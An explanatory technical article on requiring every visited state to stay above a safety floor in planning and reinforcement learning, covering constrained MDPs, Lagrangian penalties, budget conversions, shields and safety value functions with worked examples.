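# Keeping every visited state above a safety floor in planning and reinforcement learning

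## What does it mean to require that every visited state stay above a safety floor?

A safety floor is a minimum score that every situation an agent enters must reach. The idea is used in planning and reinforcement learning, two branches of artificial intelligence that deal with choosing sequences of actions. It suits problems where a single bad moment can do harm that good behaviour at other times can't make up for. Researchers call the requirement a per-state, state-wise or instantaneous constraint.

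### States, actions and policies

Planning and reinforcement learning describe the world with the same model. The *agent* makes the decisions, and the *environment* is everything it deals with. At each time step, the environment is in some *state* s, the agent takes an *action* a, and the environment moves to a new state s′. This move, called a *transition*, may be random, so the model gives a probability P(s′ | s, a) for each possible next state. The agent also receives a *reward*, a number that measures how well the task is going. States, actions, transition probabilities and rewards together make up a *Markov decision process*. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action.

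A *policy* π is a rule that picks an action in each state, or gives each action a probability. Following a policy produces a *trajectory*, the sequence s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, …. The usual aim is to find the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards, r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + …, where the discount factor γ, normally a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. A planner has the transition probabilities, or a model of them, and can use them to compute a policy. A reinforcement learning agent typically starts without them. It learns by trial and error from its own interactions (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024, *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*).

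Maximizing reward does not by itself keep the agent out of any particular state. In their survey *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2023) give the example of a self-driving car that earns a high reward by driving fast, which makes it more likely to hit someone. A designer could subtract a penalty from the reward whenever something bad happens, but enough reward elsewhere can outweigh the penalty. A constraint leaves the reward unchanged and limits which policies the agent may choose.

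### The score, the floor and the margin

The constraint needs a safety score f(s), a number for each state that is higher when the state is safer, and a floor τ, the lowest score anyone will accept. The difference g(s) = f(s) − τ is the margin. A trajectory satisfies the per-state constraint if

f(s_t) ≥ τ for every t = 0, 1, 2, …

or, equivalently, if the margin never goes negative. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, offer a homely case: the level of a water tank should never fall below 1 litre. The score is the level in litres and the floor is 1. Suppose the level runs 3, 2, 0.8, 4, 5. The margins are 2, 1, −0.2, 3 and 4, and the trajectory breaks the rule at its third state, although the average level is almost 3 litres.

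The score need not be a physical quantity. A designer who has only a list of forbidden states can set f to 0 on those states and 1 everywhere else, with a floor of 1. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) uses, among other shapes, a box that keeps each coordinate of the state between a lower and an upper bound. The score can then be the distance to the nearest bound, counted as negative outside the box, with a floor of 0. A designer can likewise combine several requirements by using the smallest of their margins, which is at least zero exactly when all of them are.

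Much of the literature states the rule as an upper limit on cost. Zhao and colleagues require C(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) ≤ w at every step, where C is the cost of a transition and w is the maximum allowed. Setting C = −f(s_t) and w = −τ gives −f(s_t) ≤ −τ, which is equivalent to f(s_t) ≥ τ. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes h(x_t) ≤ 0 for all t ≥ 0, where x is the state and h is the margin with its sign reversed. Some papers, including *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024), use costs between 0 and 1. A bounded score can be rescaled to fit this range. For a 10-litre tank, the cost could be (10 − level)/10, so a floor of 1 litre becomes a cost limit of 0.9.

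The cost version is slightly more general because a cost can depend on the action as well as the state. In another example from Zhao and colleagues, a robot holding a glass may let go only when the glass is on a stable surface. A floor on states can express this rule only if the state records whether the gripper has just opened and what was under the glass. In the papers, τ often stands for a trajectory.

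The rule directly limits which states the agent may visit, and only indirectly limits its actions. A state can be above the floor and still leave the agent no way to avoid falling below it later, so the agent has to look ahead.

### Three things called "value"

In this literature "value" can mean a state's score, its expected future reward, or something people care about.

The score f(s) depends only on the state s, while the *value function* of reinforcement learning, V_r(s), also depends on the agent's policy. V_r(s) is the discounted reward the agent can expect from s onwards if it follows a given policy. Suppose the tank's operator earns reward by delivering water. If the tank holds 1.1 litres and a large order is about to come in, the expected reward may be high even though the margin is only 0.1. A full tank that nobody will ever draw from has an excellent score but an expected reward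 of zero.

A rising reward curve is poor evidence that an agent stays above a safety floor. In an experiment in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent had to reach a goal along a slippery cliff without sliding into lava. When trained without protection, it settled at a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training. Agents trained with a shield, a component that blocks actions whose estimated risk is too high, had few safety violations and reached high reward early.

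A human value such as fairness must be measured before a floor can be set on it. *Algorithms for learning value-aligned policies considering admissibility relaxation* (2024) does this with a semantics function, f_v, which gives each state a number that rises with how well the state promotes the value v. This function can replace the safety score, and the paper sets a threshold τ on it for the equity of a water supply. The mathematics of the floor stays the same, but keeping every visited state above τ doesn't show that f_v measures fairness well.

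### An "always" condition

Temporal logic is a formal language for describing how things change over time. It adds operators such as "next", "until", "eventually" and "always" to the "and", "or" and "not" of ordinary logic. Alshiekh and colleagues write "always" as G, and *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes it as a box, □. Using G, the floor is G(f(s) ≥ τ). This is the simplest kind of "always" condition, a single operator applied to a test of the current state alone, and it is called an invariance property, or invariant. Alshiekh and colleagues contrast the tank with a harder rule, that whenever a valve opens, it must stay open for at least three seconds. Knowing that the valve is closed now isn't enough to check this rule, because we also need to know when it opened.

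Both rules are *safety properties* in the sense that Alpern and Schneider made precise in *Defining Liveness* (1985). They treat a property as the set of infinite state sequences that have it. It is a safety property if every sequence outside the set has a finite opening stretch, which later authors call a bad prefix, that no continuation can bring back into the set. To see that the floor meets this definition, let s_k be the first state with a score below τ. Every continuation of s_0, …, s_k still contains s_k, so every continuation breaks the rule. For example, a tank that fell to 0.8 litres has still broken the rule after it is refilled to 5. Alpern and Schneider call such an event "irremediable".

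A single state below τ proves that the floor was violated and shows at which step, but no finite record of safe states can prove that the floor will hold in the future. For example, a tank that has stayed above 1 litre for a year may drop below it tomorrow. A guarantee about the future also requires some knowledge of how the environment behaves.

By contrast, no finite stretch can refute what computer scientists call a *liveness* property, such as "the tank is eventually full", because the tank may still fill later. A floor does not require anything good to happen eventually. An agent that never opens the tap keeps a sealed tank above 1 litre for ever but delivers nothing. The incentive to get something done has to come from the reward.

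*Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) points out that most earlier work on quantitative safety judges states one at a time, and so misses rules about history, such as a limit on a vehicle's average speed over some period. It instead labels whole trajectories, or parts of them, as safe or unsafe. Another solution is to enlarge the state. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) run a small automaton (a machine with finitely many internal states) alongside the environment to track how much of a forbidden pattern has occurred. The new state is the pair (s, q), where q is the automaton's current internal state, and a violation is arrival in a pair whose q marks the pattern as complete. For the valve rule, q could count the seconds since the valve opened.

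If a finite automaton can recognise a safety property's bad prefixes, adding the automaton's state q to the original state s turns a rule about history back into a rule about single states. This enlarges the state space, and the policy must take both q and s as input, because a policy based on s alone may be unable to meet the requirement.

### With certainty, with a stated probability, or on average

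When chance affects the transitions, the same policy can produce a good trajectory on Monday and a bad one on Tuesday. "Every visited state" then needs a further clause about how surely the rule must hold. The common versions are these:

| Version | Condition | What it tolerates |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | P(f(s_t) ≥ τ for every t) = 1 | No drop, apart from events of probability zero |
| Stated probability, whole run | P(f(s_t) ≥ τ for every t) ≥ 1 − ε | A drop somewhere in a fraction ε of runs |
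| Stated probability, each step | P(f(s_t) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − ε, for every t | A chance ε of being below the floor at any given step |
| On average, each step | E[f(s_t)] ≥ τ, for every t | Any drop that high scores in other runs offset |

A floor on the average is much weaker than it sounds. If the tank stands at 0.2 litres in half of all runs and at 3 litres in the other half, its expected level is 1.6 litres and the condition holds. Goodall and Belardinelli make the same criticism of constrained Markov decision processes, the standard model in which the limit applies to the expected total cost of a run, because such a limit does not guarantee that unsafe events never happen. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) adds that even the best policy under such a limit can produce individual trajectories that violate the per-state condition.

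The two probability versions can differ widely, because a small risk at each step can add up to a large risk over a whole run. If each step has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being below the floor, the chance of at least one drop over 1,000 steps is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Researchers move from one version to the other with Boole's inequality, which states that the chance of at least one of several events happening is no more than the sum of their separate chances. Keeping each step's risk below ε/T therefore keeps the risk over a run of T steps below ε. Goodall and Belardinelli divide up the risk budget of a finite episode in this way. When the floor must hold with certainty, the two versions are equivalent, because zero risk at each step adds up to zero even over an endless run.

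It is better to separate what a safety limit applies to, each state or a total, from how surely it must hold. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists "expected, probabilistic, or state-wise" limits side by side, which can give the impression that a state-wise limit must always hold with certainty. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez come closer to separating the two questions when they first distinguish cumulative from instantaneous constraints and then allow an instantaneous constraint to be probabilistic.

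Wachi and colleagues observe that requiring safety with probability 1 usually increases safety but lowers reward, and they say the choice of requirement depends on the application. Sometimes certainty is not possible. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* guarantees safety only with high probability, because the sensors are noisy, disturbances affect the state, and the agent's learned model of the environment is uncertain.

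### During training or only afterwards

Training a learning agent produces a sequence of policies, π_1, π_2, …, π_n, each an adjustment of the one before. Zhao and colleagues divide the field by which of these policies must obey the constraint. *Safety after convergence* requires only the final policy to obey it, so earlier policies may break it, while *safety during training* requires every policy in the sequence to obey it.

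The difference hardly matters in a simulator, where a tank can run dry a million times without harm, but it matters on real equipment, where each violation actually happens. Two cases fall outside the problem. A planner that works through possible futures in its own model has not visited the states it considers, and, as Wachi and colleagues note, an agent that learns only from a fixed set of past records does not interact with the real environment while it trains.

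Methods that aim for safety after convergence typically use soft penalties. The agent can explore freely, so it learns efficiently, but Zhao and colleagues warn that it may sometimes have trouble converging to a safe policy. They describe two approaches to safety during training. A designer can restrict the agent from the start to policies already known to be safe, which requires a lot of prior knowledge about the environment and limits exploration. Alternatively, the agent can start with one safe policy and add others only as data confirm that they are safe. This second approach requires less prior knowledge but makes exploration even more cautious.

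Alshiekh and colleagues use the stricter standard, defining safe reinforcement learning to cover the learning phase as well as the execution phase. They also note that exploration can avoid every undesirable state only with outside knowledge. An agent that learns purely by trial and error discovers that a state is below the floor by entering it, which is already a violation if the floor applies from the first step.

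## How does a floor on every state differ from a limit on total cost?

Most research on safe reinforcement learning limits the total cost of a run, averaged across many runs. The agent may incur some cost at any step as long as this average stays within a set amount, so a policy can meet the limit and still pass through very bad states. The limit is equivalent to a floor on every state only when it is exactly zero and the cost is suitably defined.

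### The constrained Markov decision process

A *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP, is a Markov decision process with one or more cost functions added. A cost function c(s, a) gives a number, usually zero or more, for taking action a in state s, and each cost has its own limit d. With one cost, the problem is to find the policy π that maximises

J_R(π) = E[Σ γ^t r(s_t, a_t)], subject to J_C(π) = E[Σ γ^t c(s_t, a_t)] ≤ d.

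Here E is the average over all the runs that π could produce. In *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025) trace the theory to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. It is appealing partly because expected cost has the same mathematical form as expected reward, so most of the tools for maximising reward also work for limiting cost.

A planner that knows the transition probabilities can solve a small CMDP exactly. Each unknown x(s, a) is the discounted share of time the agent spends taking action a in state s. Expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of these unknowns, so the problem is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently at moderate sizes.

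### Two paths and a floor of 0.7

Suppose the floor τ is 0.7 and a planner must choose between two paths of five states each. One possible cost is 1 − f(s), which is higher for less safe states.

| Path | Scores | Mean score | Lowest score | Total of 1 − f | States below 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.40, 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1 |
| B | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0 |

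Path A has the higher average, but only path B satisfies the floor. A limit of 1 on the total of 1 − f would accept A and reject B, and a limit of 1.5 would accept both. A's four good states more than make up for its bad one, so its total is lower than B's, and no limit on this cost can accept B while rejecting A.

A cost of 1 for every state below the floor and 0 for every other state removes this credit for good states, because the total is then the number of violations. Path A now has a total cost of 1 and path B has a total cost of 0, so any limit below 1 rules out A if the agent must commit to one path. But a CMDP limits the expected total, so the agent can also choose between the paths at random.

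### A penalty that rises while the limit is exceeded

The usual way to solve a CMDP by learning is to turn the limit into a penalty. The designer introduces a weight λ ≥ 0, called a *Lagrange multiplier*, and the agent maximises

J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d).

For a fixed λ, this is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc. The algorithm also adjusts λ as training goes on:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_C(π) − d)),

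where α is a small step size. While the expected cost exceeds the limit, λ rises and violations become more expensive for the agent. Once the cost is below the limit, λ falls again. Kushwaha and colleagues describe λ as the "price" of violating the constraint.

Suppose path A earns a reward of 10 with 1 expected violation, path B earns 6 with none, and the limit is 0.5 expected violations. When λ, the penalty per violation, is 0, the agent takes A and exceeds the limit, so λ rises. Once λ passes 4, A is worth less than 10 − 4 = 6, and the agent switches to B. Expected violations drop to 0, λ falls back below 4, and the agent returns to A. Sun, Kim and How (2020) note in *FISAR* that training often oscillates and overshoots in this way.

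The best policy for this CMDP tosses a fair coin to choose between A and B. It earns 8 on average and has exactly 0.5 expected violations. Randomising like this is a known feature of CMDPs, because a mixture of policies can meet a limit exactly. However, this policy falls below the floor in half of its runs. An agent that must never fall below the floor would always take B and earn 6.

When the policy is a neural network, the penalty method doesn't guarantee that even the average cost stays within the limit. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, tested five standard algorithms on a simulated navigation task with a limit of 25 on the total cost of an episode. The three that earned the most reward had mean costs between 47 and 52.

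### What an average limit lets through

Take episodes of 100 steps and a limit of one expected violation per episode, without discounting. All of these patterns meet it:

| Pattern | Expected violations per episode | Chance of at least one violation |
|---|---|---|
| One violation in every episode | 1 | 100% |
| An independent 1% risk at each step | 1 | 63% |
| Ten violations in a tenth of episodes, none in the rest | 1 | 10% |
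| A violation at all 100 steps in 1% of episodes | 1 | 1% |

The 63% is 1 − 0.99^100, another case of small risks adding up over a run. The multiplier's update depends only on the average, so it is the same for all four patterns.

Tetteh and Fleming measured how unevenly costs are spread across episodes. They ran each trained policy for 100 test episodes and averaged the costs of the ten worst, which gives an estimate of conditional value at risk. On a task where a robot pushes an object past hazards, one algorithm had a mean cost of 20, within the limit of 25, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 204. Another algorithm had a mean cost of 8, and its worst tenth averaged 76.

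In the same study, stricter constraints did not fix this on a navigation task with many hazards. As the penalties grew, the reward fell towards zero, while the worst tenth still averaged above roughly 130. On simulated running tasks with a speed limit, several methods kept the worst tenth within 25 and still earned high reward. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that this works when the agent can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. But every task where it worked was a running task, so something else about those tasks might explain it.

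Even a policy that passes this stricter test can violate a floor many times. In the running tasks, each step above the speed limit adds 1 to the total cost, so a robot could exceed the limit for 25 steps in every episode and still pass.

Discounting makes a limit on total cost count late violations less than early ones. With γ = 0.99, a violation at step t adds 0.99^t to the total. At step 500 that is about 0.0066, so roughly 150 violations at that point count as much as one at the start. An agent that behaves perfectly for 500 steps and then violates the floor at every one of the next 500 has a discounted total of about 0.65, which satisfies a limit of 1. Discounting keeps the sums finite over endless runs, and using the same discount factor for cost and reward lets an algorithm merge them into one quantity, but neither reason concerns when harm matters. Tetteh and Fleming's algorithms learn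 from discounted costs, but the tests count every step of an episode equally, which is the better measure if late violations do as much damage as early ones.

### Where the two requirements meet

The number N of states in an episode that score below τ is the undiscounted total of the 0-or-1 cost. *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) observes, for a similar cost, that the total is zero exactly when no state in the episode violates the constraint. Sun and colleagues use the same fact to rewrite a per-state constraint as a cumulative one with a limit of zero.

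The equivalence survives randomness. N can never be negative, so no run can offset another run's violations. If its average is zero, then N must be zero in every run, apart from a set of runs with probability zero. So

E[N] ≤ 0 if and only if P(f(s_t) ≥ τ for every t) = 1.

Discounting makes no difference here, since 0.99^t is never zero. In the planner's linear program, a limit of zero forces x(s, a) = 0 for every state s below the floor, which in effect deletes those states. Training a neural network to meet that limit is harder, partly because the multiplier can then only rise.

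To keep every state above the floor, the limit has to be exactly zero. With γ = 0.99, a discounted limit of 0.005 permits a policy that is certain to violate the floor once, at step 530. An expected cost of zero is also hard to confirm by testing. An agent that violates the floor in 3% of episodes has about a 5% chance of getting through 100 test episodes without a violation.

For limits above zero there is a useful one-way relation. In their survey of constraint formulations, Wachi and colleagues show that the chance of visiting any unsafe state is at most the expected number of visits:

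P(N ≥ 1) ≤ E[N].

By Boole's inequality, the chance of any violation in an episode is at most the sum of the chances at each step, which equals the expected number of violations. A designer who wants at most a 1% chance of any violation in an episode can therefore limit the undiscounted expected number of violations to 0.01.

Limiting the expected number of violations can be stricter than necessary. Suppose an agent has ten violations in 1% of its episodes and none in the rest. The chance of a violation is 1%, but the expected number is 0.1, so a limit of 0.01 rejects the policy even if the requirement is only that the chance of a violation be at most 1%. A designer can instead count the cost only the first time the agent enters a failure state. Then N is either 0 or 1, and its average is the probability of failure. Kushwaha and colleagues describe limits of this kind for spacecraft crashes,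 falling robots and bankruptcies.

The bound does not hold for a discounted total, because discounting gives later violations less weight but doesn't make them less likely. Over 1,000 steps at γ = 0.99, the limit on the discounted total would have to be about 0.0000004 to guarantee the same 1% bound.

In the survey, a "state constraint" is a limit on the expected discounted number of visits to unsafe states. If the limit is above zero, this is an ordinary CMDP constraint and allows some unsafe visits, despite its name. The survey's closest match to a floor on every state is the "almost surely instantaneous" constraint, which requires the cost at every step to stay below a fixed threshold with probability 1.

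### Counting dangers in a robot's plan

*Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tests robot plans against a limit of zero on a count of dangerous actions. In its benchmark of 12,279 tasks, called DESPITE, a language model writes a plan and a program checks it. The program keeps a danger counter d, which starts at 0 and goes up when the robot takes certain actions under stated conditions. For example, putting a knife down on a table raises d if a child is near the table, but putting it in a drawer does not. The model's input shows that the child is there but not which actions count as dangerous.

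A plan is safe if it reaches the goal and its final danger count, d, is at most d_max. In DESPITE, d_max is 0, so one triggered danger makes the plan unsafe. The environment is deterministic, so each plan has only one outcome to check and there is no average to take. If no action can lower d, a final count of 0 also means that d was 0 throughout. Written as a floor on every state, the same requirement gives each state a score of −d and sets the floor at 0.

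The framework has two options that would break this match. One is to set d_max above 0, which allows a limited number of minor dangers and turns the test into a limit on a total. The other is to let some actions reduce d. A robot that spills water and then mops it up would then finish with d = 0 and pass, even though someone could have slipped in between. To keep the floor, the program would have to check d after every action instead of only at the end.

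Unlike a cost on states, the counter also doesn't measure how long a danger lasts. If a robot puts a knife down near a child, d increases once, while a cost of 1 for each unsafe state would keep adding up for as long as the knife lay there. A limit of zero rules out the plan either way, but with a higher limit the designer has to decide whether an hour of danger is worse than a second.

Zhang and colleagues tested 23 models, including the leading ones of late 2025, on 1,044 of the harder tasks. Gemini 3 Pro Preview failed to produce a workable plan only 0.4% of the time, but more than 28% of its plans were dangerous. Even for the safest model, GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting, nearly one in five workable plans were dangerous. So a planner can reach almost every goal and still often break a zero-danger rule that it has to infer for itself.

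### Costs that really do add up

For some kinds of harm, the total is the right thing to limit. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez give the example of an electric car, which must not use more energy than its battery holds before it reaches the next charging station. A steep hill does no harm if the rest of the route is flat. Kushwaha and colleagues list machine wear, maintenance and the side effects of medical treatment as other examples.

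Replacing a limit on total cost with a fixed cap on each step would rule out good plans. Suppose a machine can tolerate 100 units of wear over 50 shifts. A cap of 2 units per shift would keep total wear within that limit, but it would also forbid a single shift that causes 10 units, even if the machine stood idle for the other 49.

It still matters whether a limit on total cost must hold on average or in every run. A company with a large fleet of machines can pool its repair bills, so a limit on expected wear may be what it needs. Charge left over from a driver's Monday trip doesn't help if the car is stranded on Tuesday, so a limit on battery use must hold on every trip.

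Many applications need both kinds of limit. A patient may tolerate only a certain amount of a drug over a course of treatment, and only a certain amount in any one dose. Robots have energy budgets, and Kushwaha and colleagues point out that exceeding a motor's torque limit even once can cause permanent damage.

### Turning a remaining budget into a limit at each step

A total that must hold in every run can be rewritten as a floor, if the state includes how much of the budget is left. Call the whole budget B and the remaining budget R_t. Without discounting,

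R_0 = B and R_{t+1} = R_t − c(s_t, a_t).

Costs are never negative, so once R_t falls below zero it can't recover. The total stays within B exactly when R_t never goes below zero, or equivalently when c(s_t, a_t) ≤ R_t at every step. For the electric car, this is a floor of zero on the battery's charge. Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023) use this conversion in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, dividing the remaining budget by γ after each step when costs are discounted. The conversion does not cover the usual CMDP, which limits only the expected total. They consider a limit on the expected total unsuitable for a Mars rover, where a single violation could end the mission.

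Sun and colleagues argue that an allowance for a whole episode cannot be divided among individual moments. They give the example of a video game where a player can survive a certain number of attacks. They are right if the limits must be fixed in advance, because nobody knows when the attacks will come. A limit based on the remaining allowance avoids this problem because it depends on what has happened so far. Under such a limit, a player who can survive three hits may take them all at once or spread them out.

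The drawback is that the agent may use up the budget too early. In an example from the 2023 paper, the limit at the current step is 0.1 but every available action has a cost of 0.5, so the agent has no permitted action. Checking each step's cost against the remaining budget doesn't prevent this, because the agent used too much of the budget in earlier steps.

Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, handle this by looking ahead. Let Q(s, a) be the lowest expected future cost after taking action a in state s, including the cost of a itself. The agent may take a only if Q(s, a) fits within its current budget. This rule works with the exact remaining budget when nothing is random, but it can fail when transitions are random. Suppose the budget is 5 and a zero-cost action leads, with equal probability, to a state where the agent must incur at least 2 more units of cost or one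 where it must incur at least 8. The lowest expected cost is 5, so the action is allowed, but an agent that reaches the second state has only 5 units left to cover at least 8.

Their solution is to change how the budget updates. Leaving out discounting, the new budget is V(s′) + R − Q(s, a), where V(s′) is the lowest expected cost from the next state s′ and R is the current budget. In the example, R − Q(s, a) = 0, so the agent receives a budget of 2 in the low-cost state and 8 in the high-cost one. These average 5, and the agent always has a permitted action. However, the guarantee applies to the expected total, so an unlucky run can cost 8 when the original budget was 5.

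Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, paces the spending instead. The method, called the Constraint Projection Safety Shield (CPSS), divides the remaining budget by the number of steps left. For an episode of T steps, the cap on the cost of step t is

b_t = R_t / (T − t + ε) × g,

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The factor g is between 0 and 1 and becomes smaller when traffic is dense or changing quickly. If the action proposed by the agent would cost more than b_t, CPSS replaces it with a fallback action.

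If a fallback within the cap always exists and the cost estimates are accurate, the total can't exceed B. Each step costs at most the cap b_t, which is never more than the remaining budget R_t, so R_t never becomes negative. This argument is simpler than the paper's theorem, which assumes that the caps add up to no more than B, though they often add up to more when the agent uses less of the budget than it could.

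As long as every action respects its cap, the budget part of Tomashevskiy's formula never lowers the cap, and only the traffic factor can. This differs slightly from Tomashevskiy's description, in which the cap tightens as the agent uses up its budget. If ε and g are ignored, a budget of 10 for 10 steps gives a first cap of 1. The cap stays at 1 if the agent spends exactly 1 at every step. If the agent spends nothing, the cap rises to 2 after five steps and to 10 after nine.

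CPSS therefore doesn't enforce a floor on every state, because an agent that has kept its costs low can use the remaining budget on one very bad step at the end. If each violation has a cost of 1, a budget of 5 violations over 100 steps gives a first cap of 0.05, which forbids any violation. If g stays at 1, violations remain forbidden until the last four steps, when the agent may commit one at each step. A designer who wants a floor as well as a budget could use the smaller of b_t and a fixed cap.

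Tomashevskiy tested CPSS on four simulated driving tasks, each with four levels of change in the traffic. The cost measured how close the car came to other vehicles or to hazards such as the edge of the road. Adding CPSS to an already trained agent cut the average collision rate by about 92%, from 0.0822 to 0.0069. The baseline was the same agent with no shield, so the result doesn't show whether the changing cap works better than a fixed one. Although there were fewer collisions, the car's minimum distance from danger was smaller with CPSS in 15 of the 16 combinations of task and traffic level. If the safety score were distance, its lowest value would have fallen in those 15 cases.

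## Why is it not enough to check the next state?

The simplest way to enforce a floor is to reject any action whose next state is below τ. This check can still let the agent enter a state from which a violation is unavoidable, so the agent also has to know the lowest margin it will reach from each state if it acts as safely as it can.

### A car that brakes too late

A car is d cells from a wall and moves v cells per step. At each step the driver can raise the speed by 1, lower it by 1 or keep it the same, and the car then moves forward at the new speed. It can't reverse. The safety score is d and the floor is 1, so the margin is d − 1.

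Suppose the car is at d = 3 with v = 3. Braking lowers the speed to 2 and brings the car to d = 1, exactly on the floor, so a one-step check allows it. At the next step the driver can slow only to 1, which takes the car to d = 0. The crash was already certain at d = 3, even though the margin was 2. If the car starts one cell farther away, at d = 4 with v = 3, braking takes it to d = 2 and then to d = 1, where it stops.

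Checking two or three steps ahead still fails at higher speeds. Braking as hard as possible from speed v takes (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 = v(v − 1)/2 cells. A car with 6 cells left at speed 4 passes a two-step check but hits the wall on the third step. At speed 30 with 435 cells left, the car passes a 28-step check but hits the wall on step 29.

If the car could stop within one step, checking the next state would be enough, because every state above the floor would have a safe action. Fridovich-Keil, Fisac and Tomlin (2018), in *Safely Probabilistically Complete Real-Time Planning and Exploration in Unknown Environments*, note that most motion planners avoid the difficulty by assuming either that the vehicle can stop this quickly or that the map is complete. Neither assumption suits a fixed-wing aircraft flying with limited visibility.

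Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, study swerving on slippery roads, where a car may miss the obstacle and still spin. Their safety score combines the gap to the obstacle with a measure of the car's stability. They argue that checks on the current state can fail in hard manoeuvres, because later steering and disturbances may take the car from a safe state to an unsafe one.

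### Recoverable states

A state is *recoverable* if it is above the floor and some way of acting keeps every later state above the floor too. Every other state is *doomed*, even if it is above the floor now. If we write the car's state as (d, v), then (4, 3) is recoverable and (3, 3) is doomed.

*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) calls the set of recoverable states the "viability kernel". Jiang and colleagues instead start with the "backward reachable tube", the set of states from which some disturbance can force a violation within a given time, whatever the driver does.

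Fridovich-Keil and colleagues use "viable" in a stricter sense. They call a state viable only if there is a known safe route from it to the robot's goal or back to the robot's starting point. An aircraft that can circle forever in a closed valley but can't get out is in a recoverable state that is not viable in this sense.

From every recoverable state, at least one action leads to another recoverable state. An agent that always picks such an action never falls below the floor, so it only needs to look one step ahead if it checks whether the next state is recoverable. The difficulty is in determining which states are recoverable.

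### The safety value function

The *safety value function* V(s) gives the lowest margin that the agent will meet from s onwards if it acts as safely as possible. When transitions are deterministic,

V(s) = max over ways of acting of min{g(s_0), g(s_1), g(s_2), …}, with s_0 = s.

A state is recoverable exactly when V(s) ≥ 0.

Nobody has to compare whole trajectories to find V. The lowest margin along a trajectory is either the current margin or the lowest margin from the next state onwards, whichever is smaller. The agent can't change the current margin g(s), so the best it can do is move to the next state s′ with the highest V. This gives

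V(s) = min{g(s), max over actions of V(s′)}.

This is a *Bellman equation*, which expresses the value of a state in terms of the values of the states that can follow it. The Bellman equation for reward adds the current reward to the value of the next state. This one takes the smaller of two numbers instead, so a good state later on can never make up for a bad one.

A planner can solve the equation by repeated sweeps. It starts with V_0(s) = g(s) for every state, then puts these numbers into the right-hand side to get V_1, and so on. After k sweeps, V_k(s) is the lowest margin over the next k steps under the safest behaviour.

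| State (d, v) | V_0 | V_1 | V_2 | V_3 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | Doomed |
| (3, 3) | 2 | 0 | −1 | −1 | Doomed |
| (4, 3) | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Recoverable |
| (6, 4) | 5 | 2 | 0 | −1 | Doomed |
| (7, 4) | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Recoverable |

To compute V_1 for (3, 3), the planner compares the margins of the three possible next states. Braking leads to (1, 2), which has a margin of 0, and the other two actions lead to negative margins. V_1 is the smaller of the margin at (3, 3), which is 2, and the best next margin, which is 0, so V_1 is 0. By the second sweep, the value of (1, 2) has dropped to −1 because every action from there ends at the wall or beyond it, so the value of (3, 3) drops to −1 as well. Each sweep accounts for violations one step further ahead.

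If the speed never exceeds 4, three sweeps settle every state. In this example, the answer also has a formula, because the safest action is always to brake:

V(d, v) = d − 1 − v(v − 1)/2.

The driver can take any action that keeps V at or above zero. From (10, 2) the car can accelerate to (7, 3), where V is 3. Accelerating again would lead to (3, 4). A one-step check would allow this because 3 cells is above the floor, but V(3, 4) = −4 rules it out. A shield can apply the same test on V to every action an agent proposes.

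### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

Control engineers solve the same problem for systems that move continuously, using a method called *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability*. The state changes at a rate F(s, a, w), where a is the control and w is a disturbance such as wind. Both can vary from moment to moment, and the method assumes that the disturbance is always as harmful as its limits allow. For a horizon that ends at time T, V(s, t) is the lowest margin between t and T under the best control and the worst disturbance. It satisfies

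0 = min{g(s) − V, ∂V/∂t + max over a of min over w of ∇V · F(s, a, w)}.

At each state and time, at least one of the two terms in the braces is zero. If the first is zero, the current margin is the lowest that will occur. If the second is zero, the lowest margin comes later, and V stays constant along the best path. The minimum in the Bellman equation has the same two cases.

The standard solution method divides the state space into a grid and sweeps over it. With 100 grid points for each variable, a three-variable system needs a million points and a six-variable system needs a trillion. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), reports that engineers have used the grid method in practice on systems with at most six dimensions. The learned versions it lists handle many more, including one with a 112-dimensional state based on lidar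 readings, but they lose the assurance that the computed V is correct.

### Why learning methods add a discount

A learning agent usually can't sweep over every state. Instead, it stores its estimate of V in a neural network and, for each state it visits, moves the estimate towards the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. The right-hand side includes the network's own estimate for the next state, so early in training the values it moves towards are mostly guesses.

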